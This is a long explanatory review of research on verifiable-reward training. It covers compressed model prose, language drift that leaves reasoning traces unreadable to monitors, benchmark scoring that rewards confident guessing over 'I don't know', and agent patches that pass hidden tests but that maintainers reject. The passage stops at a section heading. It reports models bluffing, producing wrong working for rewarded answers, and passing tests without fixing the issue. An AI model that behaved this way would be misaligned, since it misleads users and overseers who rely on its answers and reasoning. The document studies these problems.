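Writers and speakers balance their own effort against the need to be understood. For instance, they are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. Clark and colleagues suggest that training on maths and code removes the need to be understood. A model that has to solve long problems in a limited space still gains from putting more information into each word, but the program that checks its answer doesn't need clear wording. The researchers think human ratings are a less likely cause of dense language, since raters tend to reward longer replies.

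Their test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Each prompt described an event in a structured format, such as a giver, a gift and a recipient, and the model had to express it in one sentence. English often allows two versions. "Gave his wife a gift", for example, is one token shorter than "gave a gift to his wife", where a token is a word or part of a word. The reward was

R = c·f − λ|y|,

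where c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly, f is 1 if its format is right, |y| is its length in tokens and λ is the price of each token. With λ at 0.03, a correct sentence of 12 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 11 tokens earns 0.67.

That small difference matters because the training method compares 16 attempts at the same sentence and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Once all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only because of length.

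A penalty on drift, with strength β, limits the effect. If two equally correct versions differ by Δ tokens, optimal training multiplies the odds of the shorter one by exp(λΔ/β). Suppose the model starts with no preference, the versions differ by one token and β is 0.04. The shorter version's share should then rise from 50% to 56% when λ is 0.01, to 68% when λ is 0.03 and to 92% when λ is 0.1. When β is zero, the penalty no longer limits the shift, which depends only on how long training lasts.

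The experiment broadly followed this pattern. The preference for short versions rose gradually when the drift penalty was applied and abruptly when it wasn't. Without the penalty, the models in every run with a positive λ ended up choosing the short version almost all the time, and more than 98% of the time for the two constructions with an optional "that". Human writers choose between the versions according to context, which the trained models largely stopped doing.

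The habit also spread to some constructions outside the training set. The models began to drop "that" from phrases such as "spoke slowly so that we could follow along". It spread much less to unrelated constructions. Only one of four shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only when there was no drift penalty. (In one of the other three, the model already preferred the short form before training.)

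Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument requires a scarce resource, which Kirchner and colleagues' experiment lacked. The length penalty makes tokens scarce because each one reduces the reward, and words that only help the reader are among the first the model drops.

This experiment is still far from explaining Claudish. Its short versions are normal English, and nobody would have serious trouble reading "the book the professor wrote". It explains missing words better than invented compounds or odd metaphors. It also doesn't show that the developers of the nine models penalised length in this way. Pressure to save tokens would not by itself produce replies that are both dense and long, which is how Anthropic describes the prose of one of its recent models. The preference for technical shorthand may have come partly from the models' training on code and technical documents, which would not require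 a length penalty.

### Language drift in the reasoning trace

Sullivan and Koller, at Saarland University in Germany, study *language drift*, in which a model's wording moves away from ordinary human language during training. They focus on reasoning traces, some of which are far stranger than Claudish. A trace that METR published from its evaluation of GPT-5 contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". In 2025 the researcher Arun Jose found similar passages in the traces of other frontier models. According to Sullivan and Koller, deleting these passages made the models perform considerably worse, so the text seems to be useful to models even when people can't understand it.

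Their definition of drift uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P be the distribution of texts that people would write in response to a prompt x, and let π be the model's distribution. The divergence is

D(P ‖ π) = Σ P(s) · ln[P(s)/π(s)],

where the sum runs over every possible text s. It is zero if the model gives every text the same probability as people do, and large if the model rarely writes what people often write. Sullivan and Koller define a model's drift, LD(π), as the expected value of D(P ‖ π) over the prompts that people give. Each "text" here consists of a reasoning trace z and a final answer y.

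Suppose people asked for the merge rule write "Only owners can merge" 90% of the time and "Merge is owner-gated" 10% of the time. Various models would drift as follows.

| Model writes the plain version | Model writes the jargon version | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.82 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.37 |

The model in the last row almost always writes the plain sentence, yet it has drifted as far as one that uses jargon half the time. A model that *never* used the jargon would have infinite drift. The definition has this awkward property because KL divergence measures how different the model's writing is from people's, even when the difference makes a text easier to read.

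Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems. They assume that texts have a maximum length and that people and models give every possible text at least a tiny probability.

- **Drift under RLVR has no upper limit.** In symbols, sup LD(π) = ∞ over all training runs in which the expected reward never falls. To see why, take a model that always gives the right answer but precedes it with whatever trace people would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, because the reward ignores the trace, while the drift grows without limit.
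- **Drift under supervised fine-tuning has an upper limit.** Supervised fine-tuning is the step in which a model learns to imitate example texts. For any set of examples and any starting model, there is a finite γ such that LD(π) ≤ γ, provided the model's fit to the examples never gets worse. The examples include the trace, so a model that stopped writing such traces would fit them badly.
- **Any cap on drift also caps the reward.** Let R(ε) be the highest expected reward of any model whose drift is at most ε. For every ε there is a larger cap δ with R(δ) > R(ε).

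The two results on training methods compare worst cases. They don't show that RLVR usually causes drift, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that one fine-tuning run could cause more drift than one RLVR run on the same task. The finite limit γ could also be very large, especially if the example texts were written by a model that had drifted.

The theorem about RLVR does capture the fact that the reward doesn't depend on wording. Clark and colleagues observed the effect of this directly when they set both the length penalty and the drift penalty to zero. Some training runs ended up always using the short version of a sentence and others never did, depending only on the random seed. A correctness reward may similarly leave wording to chance.

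### Three small models learn school maths

To find out when drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, using a different random seed each time.

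Nobody can calculate the true human distribution P, so the researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each reasoning trace off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then tried to guess the answer from each partial trace, without seeing the question. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's own answer, right or wrong. The idea is that a reader who can follow the reasoning should be able to predict the answer.

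The legibility differences below are areas under a curve across the ten cut-off points, not percentages. They show the direction and relative size of the gap. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow than the fine-tuned ones.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
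| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last column compares saved copies of the models that have similar accuracy, so the gap is less likely to exist only because one method produced a model that was better at maths.

Qwen showed almost no difference, and Sullivan and Koller think this is because much of its improvement could come from learning when to stop. Before training, its last answer was right on 20% of problems. On another 41%, its first answer was right, but it then kept inventing and answering further questions until it ran out of space. Stopping after the first answer would therefore have raised its score from 20% to about 61%, roughly two thirds of the total improvement. The same calculation gives only 8% and 3% for Llama and Gemma, so they had to learn to solve the problems.

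The proposed explanation is that a model's language drifts when it has to discover new behaviour, but not when training only brings out something it could already do. If so, drift should be worst on the hardest problems, where developers most want progress. The hypothesis is plausible, but only one of the three models, Qwen, is an example of the second case. Qwen also differed from the others in size, accuracy and earlier training, and any of these might have kept its traces legible.

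A further test measured how well models could read the traces of siblings, which were trained in the same way from the same starting point but with a different seed. Siblings trained with RLVR read each other's traces less well than fine-tuned siblings did, by 0.17 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemma. For Qwen, the RLVR siblings did better by 0.56. Each Llama or Gemma run had apparently drifted in its own way. This is a problem for using one model to monitor another's reasoning, since even a model with the same training may not be able to follow it.

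The sample traces are less alarming than the theory. In one problem, John buys two pairs of $60 shoes for each of his three children. The fine-tuned Llama solves it in two short lines. The RLVR-trained Llama writes that the shoes for John's three children are two pairs of shoes for each of his three children, and continues like this until it reaches $360. Its trace is clumsy and wordy rather than compressed, but any adult could follow it. The readers saw only a fixed share of each trace, so some of the legibility gap may reflect how late the important calculations came.

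A Gemma sample shows a more serious fault. In the problem, Lily made 50 friends, Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the task is to find their combined total. After RLVR, the model correctly gives Amy 70 friends. It then calculates Lily's total as 50 + 50 = 100 and adds 20 to get 120. The final answer is right, so the solution earns full reward, but it would badly confuse a pupil who tried to learn from it.

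Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models never became as illegible as some frontier models, and that they tested only one dataset. They did not test the theorem about reward.

### Can an accurate model still write a readable reply?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the reward theorem that developers must accept more and more drift to keep advancing with RLVR. The proof supports this much less strongly than the wording suggests, because it relies on people sometimes giving wrong answers. A model that maximises its reward assigns zero probability to wrong answers, so its divergence from people is infinite even if it writes clearly.

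For example, suppose people solve a certain problem correctly 70% of the time and always show readable working. A model imitates their solutions exactly but discards most of the failed ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, its drift is 0.15. The drift rises to 0.78 at 99% and 1.46 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Yet a person could have written everything the model writes. Under the theorem, this counts as language drift that keeps getting worse, although most users would call the model a good tutor.

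Sullivan and Koller partly anticipate the objection. They concede that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the traces. But they argue that on problems people can't solve, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept writing those traces and followed them with right answers would have changed what the words meant. That is true, but the model could instead write correct working that, like many good mathematical proofs, people would understand but rarely come up with themselves.

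The theorem also covers only a trace and a final answer that a program can check, not a separately written reply. If the model, or a separate translator like Kim and Lee's, later explains the finished result in plain English, the explanation can't lower a reward that depends only on what came before it.

Drift in the trace would still be a problem for people who want to monitor what a model is planning. It matters to a user who wants to know what an agent did to their code only if the language of the trace spreads to the reply. That could easily happen, since the same network writes both and the reply directly follows the trace. An agent's reply may also follow hours of notes that only the model has used. But neither paper shows that the language does spread. Sullivan and Koller measured traces, and Clark and colleagues measured replies from models whose training they could not vary. Their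 length-penalty experiment found that a new habit spread readily to similar constructions and hardly at all to different ones, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that odd language in maths working leads to odd language in emails.

### Hard to understand, or just tiresome?

Another possible explanation is that people understand Claudish well enough but are sick of it. "This point earns its keep" is easy to follow, but it may be infuriating by the fiftieth time, and a reader who recognises the phrase as typical of a model might stop reading charitably. Complaints would then grow with the number of people who use agents all day, even if the prose stayed the same.

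If the style is hard to read because its vocabulary is unfamiliar, regular users should find it easier over time. Deng expects this, and the University of Waterloo quotes him admitting that he now describes things as "byte-identical" himself. If the problem is repetition, regular users should be the most annoyed. The same person could also learn to read the messages easily and still come to hate the repetition.

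Fatigue can't account for everything, because Clark and colleagues counted difficult features in the text itself and found more of them in some models' writing than in others'. But they didn't test readers, so their results don't show how much of the public complaint is about comprehension. A useful experiment would compare original and plain versions of the same agent reports, using readers with a little and a lot of experience of agents. The readers would say what they should do next and, separately, how much they disliked the writing.

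The remedy depends on whether the stock phrases bore readers or confuse them. Varying the phrases would relieve boredom but could make the text harder to understand, because readers would see several names for the same thing. A programmer who has learned that "land" means "merge" is helped more by an agent that consistently uses one of the two words.

### Rewards and instructions for plainer prose

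DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. DeepSeek added a training incentive to keep to one language, which improved readability but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller consider this result consistent with their reward theorem. They also doubt that mixing languages is always drift, since bilingual people do it too. The incentive applied to the trace, where the model was working out its answer, so the result can't be used to estimate how much performance would fall if plain language were required only in the reply.

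Anthropic has focused mostly on the model's replies, offering instructions that customers can add to their prompts. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* acknowledges that after long working sessions the model can produce "dense arrow-chain shorthand", overly technical phrasing and references to thinking the user never saw. Users of Fable 5 see only a summary of its reasoning trace. The suggested instruction allows terse notes while the model is working, but asks it to open the final summary with the outcome, write in complete sentences, explain each file or setting it mentions, drop any labels it invented along the way, and choose clarity over brevity when it can't have both.

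The guide also distinguishes between shortening a reply by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next and shortening it by squeezing every detail into fragments. Anthropic recommends the first. This suggests that a crude length penalty would be a poor way to train for concise replies, because both methods save tokens and the second requires no judgement about the reader.

The next version had a related fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has a section on "writing density" for customers who find that the prose "runs long and dense". A DAIR.AI Academy tutorial, *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, reproduces the instruction that Anthropic recommends. The instruction defines mannered prose as writing that "substitutes metaphor and flourish for direct statement", contrasts "a dial worth turning" with "a parameter worth varying", and tells the model to use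 a literal phrase whenever one is available. In the tutorial's own example, a message to customers of a budgeting app promises that automatic imports will give their budget "a clearer runway". The edited version says that automatic imports can save time.

Such instructions are easy to add and don't change the model's reasoning. However, they only help people who know about them, and a beginner who can't understand an agent's report is perhaps the least likely to look for a prompting guide. The Fable 5 guide says that its instruction mitigates the problem, but gives no measurements of how well readers understood the results.

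Users have also written their own instructions. *Pairing with AI #2*, a blog post about Opus 5's "unintelligible output", recommends making the model write in Simplified Technical English, a controlled form of English developed for aircraft maintenance manuals. After a few days, its author reported that the model had stopped using strange analogies, invented jargon and several synonyms for one thing. This is one user's account, but consistent terms would directly fix the trouble with "merge" and "land".

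A plug-in called *claudish-to-english* goes further and separates the two jobs. A second language model, which by default runs on the user's own computer, rewrites each of Claude's messages in plain English. Only the text on the screen changes, so Claude continues to work from its original wording. The design is close to Kim and Lee's, but it lacks the training that rewarded their translator for keeping the answer, so the rewriting model may introduce mistakes. For instance, the owner in "Merge is owner-gated" could be whoever controls the project or whoever is responsible for that part of the code. A translation that confidently chose the wrong one would be easier to read than the original but more likely to mislead.

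Training can evidently improve the style as well. The evidence includes the lower scores for Opus 5.5 and some informal evidence from Fable 5.1. Anthropic lists readable progress updates among Fable 5.1's additions. Every, a technology publication, reported in a review that its testers found the model's explanations easier to follow than before and noticed fewer stock phrases, although the model still routinely exceeded the word counts they asked for. Clark and colleagues' data include Fable 5 but neither 5.1 nor the current Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presents on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page as its most capable model for technical work. Running the same counts on all three would show whether the prose has become plainer as the models have become more capable, or whether users have become better at reading it.

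## Exam-style scoring that rewards guessing

For their 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Plausible but false statements like these are known as *hallucinations*. The researchers argue that they persist partly because developers grade models the way schools grade exams.

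On most benchmarks, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore scores 0.4 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer key. A model that always guesses can therefore be expected to outscore one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know" when uncertain.

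For a user, a wrong answer can be much worse than none. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but someone who asks for the deadline to appeal against a court ruling could lose the right to appeal by trusting a wrong date. If the assistant had said "I don't know", they would have checked the court's website. Kirchner and colleagues' maths checker only left legibility out of its scoring, but on a benchmark of this kind an assistant loses the chance of a point each time it admits that it doesn't know.

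RLVR's reward has the same structure. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question, says "I don't know" in 15 of them and guesses correctly in the other. Only the guess earns a reward, so training makes guessing more likely.

### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that featured on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine marked results as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which runs tests on a model's fixes for software bugs. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help solve the problem, so "I don't know" could score less than a partly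 false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Measuring calibration can't replace a penalty for errors, because a model that got every question wrong with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction to make its best guess.

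| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, an accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good.

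GPT-5-mini also abstained on sensible questions. When told to guess, it answered 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right.

These errors begin in pretraining, before benchmark scores play a role. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will tend to make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training is meant to correct this, but a model that learns to abstain instead of guessing loses points on most benchmarks. The argument explains the incentives convincingly. But the researchers did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring systems, so their work doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks.

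### Abstentions that disappear in training

In their position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) look for the effect in trained models. They describe an "RLVR tax", a set of costs that can accompany higher scores. One is that models answer confidently where they previously abstained.

The researchers compared related models on factual questions and counted how many each left unanswered. To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, they calculated accuracy only on questions that both models in a comparison had attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

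| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| … after imitating reasoning traces | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| … with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary assistant | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| … after imitating reasoning traces | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| … with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
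| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

A calibration error of 0.6 is very large. If all of the error came from overconfidence, the first model was right 12.5% of the time while its stated confidence averaged about 72%.

The larger Qwen model left 63 questions unanswered, down from 2,492, with almost no change in accuracy on the shared questions, so it apparently became more willing to answer without knowing more. However, nearly all of this change was already present in the version trained by imitation. The imitated traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the Qwen models may have inherited the habit, but their figures can't show that RLVR caused it.

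The DeepSeek comparison is closer to a test of reinforcement learning, and its results are mixed. R1 left 399 fewer questions unanswered than V3, yet its calibration and its accuracy on shared questions improved. Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest. A user who wants as many right answers as possible might well prefer R1, but someone who relied on V3's abstentions to know when to look elsewhere would have lost most of those warnings.

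The counts are also somewhat rough, because the researchers treated a question as unanswered whenever they could not extract an answer, and the question sets differed between model families. Tu and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate, the accuracy on shared questions and a measure of calibration with every accuracy score. Readers could then at least see when a model has gained points by attempting more questions.

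### Announcing the price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what a model can expect if it answers when it is 40% or 80% sure.

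| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, 40% sure | Expected score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary scoring is the first row. At t = 0.75, the model that is 40% sure loses 1.4 points on average by guessing and does better to abstain, while the one that is 80% sure should still answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

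Exams have long penalised wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The newer idea is to tell the model what the penalty is, so that it can adjust how often it guesses and do well whether the penalty is high or low. Without that information, a model that guesses rarely scores better when the penalty is high, and one that guesses often scores better when it is low.

The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models when the experiment began. To guard against hallucination, each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy, with Grok 4 falling from 0.49 to 0.36. When the scoring included a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

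The precaution also raised scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough to make caution worthwhile. Stating the penalty raised scores even without the precaution, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, because the models adjusted their behaviour. But they did not adjust enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without the precaution and would have done better by never answering.

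Kalai and colleagues also report gains when the stated penalty is zero, where the score is accuracy. But in that condition the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't mean that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

### Benchmarks that now penalise errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark with a similar penalty in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes it as a test of factual recall in fields where people use models for work, such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero at launch, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

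Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 44. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest, at 4%. Fable 5.2 has the best score mainly because it answers so many questions correctly. If each error subtracted 9 points, the same answers would score about −29, although the model might abstain more if the prompt stated the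 penalty.

A prominent leaderboard now also uses this kind of scoring. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this sort of change because they doubt that specialist hallucination tests can outweigh the headline figures. They also cite Anthropic's use of a net score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

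Adoption is still partial. Artificial Analysis continues to run GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and the penalty in its own benchmark doesn't vary with the stakes. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This removes the reward for bluffing successfully, but a model that bluffs and fails still scores no worse than one that submits nothing.

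### Models that learn to give up

Developers can put the same penalty into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But a badly designed reward can produce a model that hardly answers anything.

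*KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Suppose right answers earn 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, and the model responds to a hard question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions, which scored above average, and discourages answering. Once all eight responses are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The threshold calculation treats p as fixed, but p is supposed to rise during training, and it can't rise much if the model stops answering.

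*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this problem as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The fix it proposes resembles a 2025 method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, in which the model reports a confidence q with its answer. In a simple version, the reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.16 when the model reports 40% confidence and −0.09 when it reports 90%.

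The paper finds that correctness must carry more weight than the confidence term. If the confidence term counted double, a guess honestly reported at 40% confidence would earn −0.08 on average. The model could score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Other methods adjust the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, sets the basic reward at one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so the model earns little for abstaining on a question it usually gets right. The method then raises the reward if the model abstains too rarely overall, and lowers it if the model abstains too often.

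An earlier approach trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow any confidence threshold it is given, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities. This method applies the idea behind Kalai and colleagues' benchmark rule to training.

### When a refusal fails the user

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm to a particular user, which the designers of a general benchmark can't know, and that any stated value will be somewhat arbitrary. The choice can change a ranking. When AA-Omniscience launched, Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, but xAI's Grok 4 would have been first if errors had carried no penalty.

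In ordinary use, people rarely say how confident an assistant should be before it answers, so the assistant has to infer the threshold. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an expansion for an acronym with making a mistake about how much weight a lift can carry. A benchmark that states the threshold can't test whether a model recognises the difference between such errors. Inferring the threshold is especially important where users tend to over-trust the reply, as they may with medical answers.

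The rule also gives every abstention the same score, however much the user loses by it. Someone trying to remember a film's title can check a suggestion in seconds, so even a guess with a 40% chance of being right is useful if the assistant labels it as a guess. A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate while providing little of this help. The lowest rate on the earlier AA-Omniscience leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers and declined nearly all the other questions. The net score partly corrects for this, because a model that declines everything gets 0. However, a model that is right half the time and wrong the other half also gets 0, even though it is more useful for looking up film titles.

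Many good replies fall between a full answer and a refusal. "Sometime in the autumn" would have been a true and possibly sufficient answer about Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since an assistant can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user a question. If the assistant reported its confidence, users could apply their own thresholds. But some users ignore such warnings, and Kalai and colleagues think that withholding a doubtful answer from them may be safer than giving it with a low confidence score.

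## Code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, but programmers can usually fix a bug in many ways, so coding benchmarks run an agent's code instead of comparing it with an answer key. Running the code shows whether the program works, which seems a much better check, but it doesn't show whether the people responsible for the program would want the code.

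### How hidden tests score a change

Each task in SWE-bench starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that someone has already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's files. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the patched code. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent sees neither group and gets credit only if every test passes.

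In the original projects, tests were only part of the decision to accept a change. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, reads it and decides whether to merge it. Maintainers care whether the code works and whether the next programmer will understand it. They expect documentation and new tests, and they dislike patches that alter unrelated files or duplicate something the project already has. Hidden tests check whether the code works, but they measure almost none of these other qualities.

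An agent can do the task in good faith, pass the tests and still produce a patch that a maintainer would not accept. This failure differs from metric gaming, in which the agent makes the tests pass without doing the task. Hiding the tests is a fairly good defence against gaming, but it doesn't make the code more readable.

### What reviewers found in patches that passed

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 issues from two large, mature projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed all the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues, including four patches that had passed, and judged that none of the 15 was ready to merge.

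| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The patches that passed the tests usually did the main job, but they had the other problems about as often as the patches that failed. Only four patches passed, so 75% means three patches.

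One issue was a request for a function that cuts out part of a text by counting the characters a reader sees. This is hard because computers store some emoji as several characters joined together. The agent's version passed the project's 26 thorough tests, but it did not use an existing function for counting such characters, included redundant input checks, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

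For all the patches that passed, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers took. The agent may still have saved them some work, unless reading an unfamiliar patch takes up the difference. The estimates are rough, and METR's researchers made them without the original developers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. Five models wrote them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

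Maintainers sometimes disagree even about good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

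Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't resolve the issue, so passing all the tests did not guarantee even correctness. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, an area where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

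METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures involve some extrapolation, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who uses test scores to forecast agents' future abilities.

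The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises the patch after comments from the maintainer. METR thinks that better prompts and some feedback could fix many of the problems. But METR also made acceptance easier by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common fault among the patches that passed in 2025. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and there was only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

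Neither study shows that training on test results caused the poor quality. METR suggests that RLVR might make models better at work that a program can check, but it did not compare models trained in different ways. The studies do show that a test score can't replace a maintainer's decision.

### Tests that reject working code

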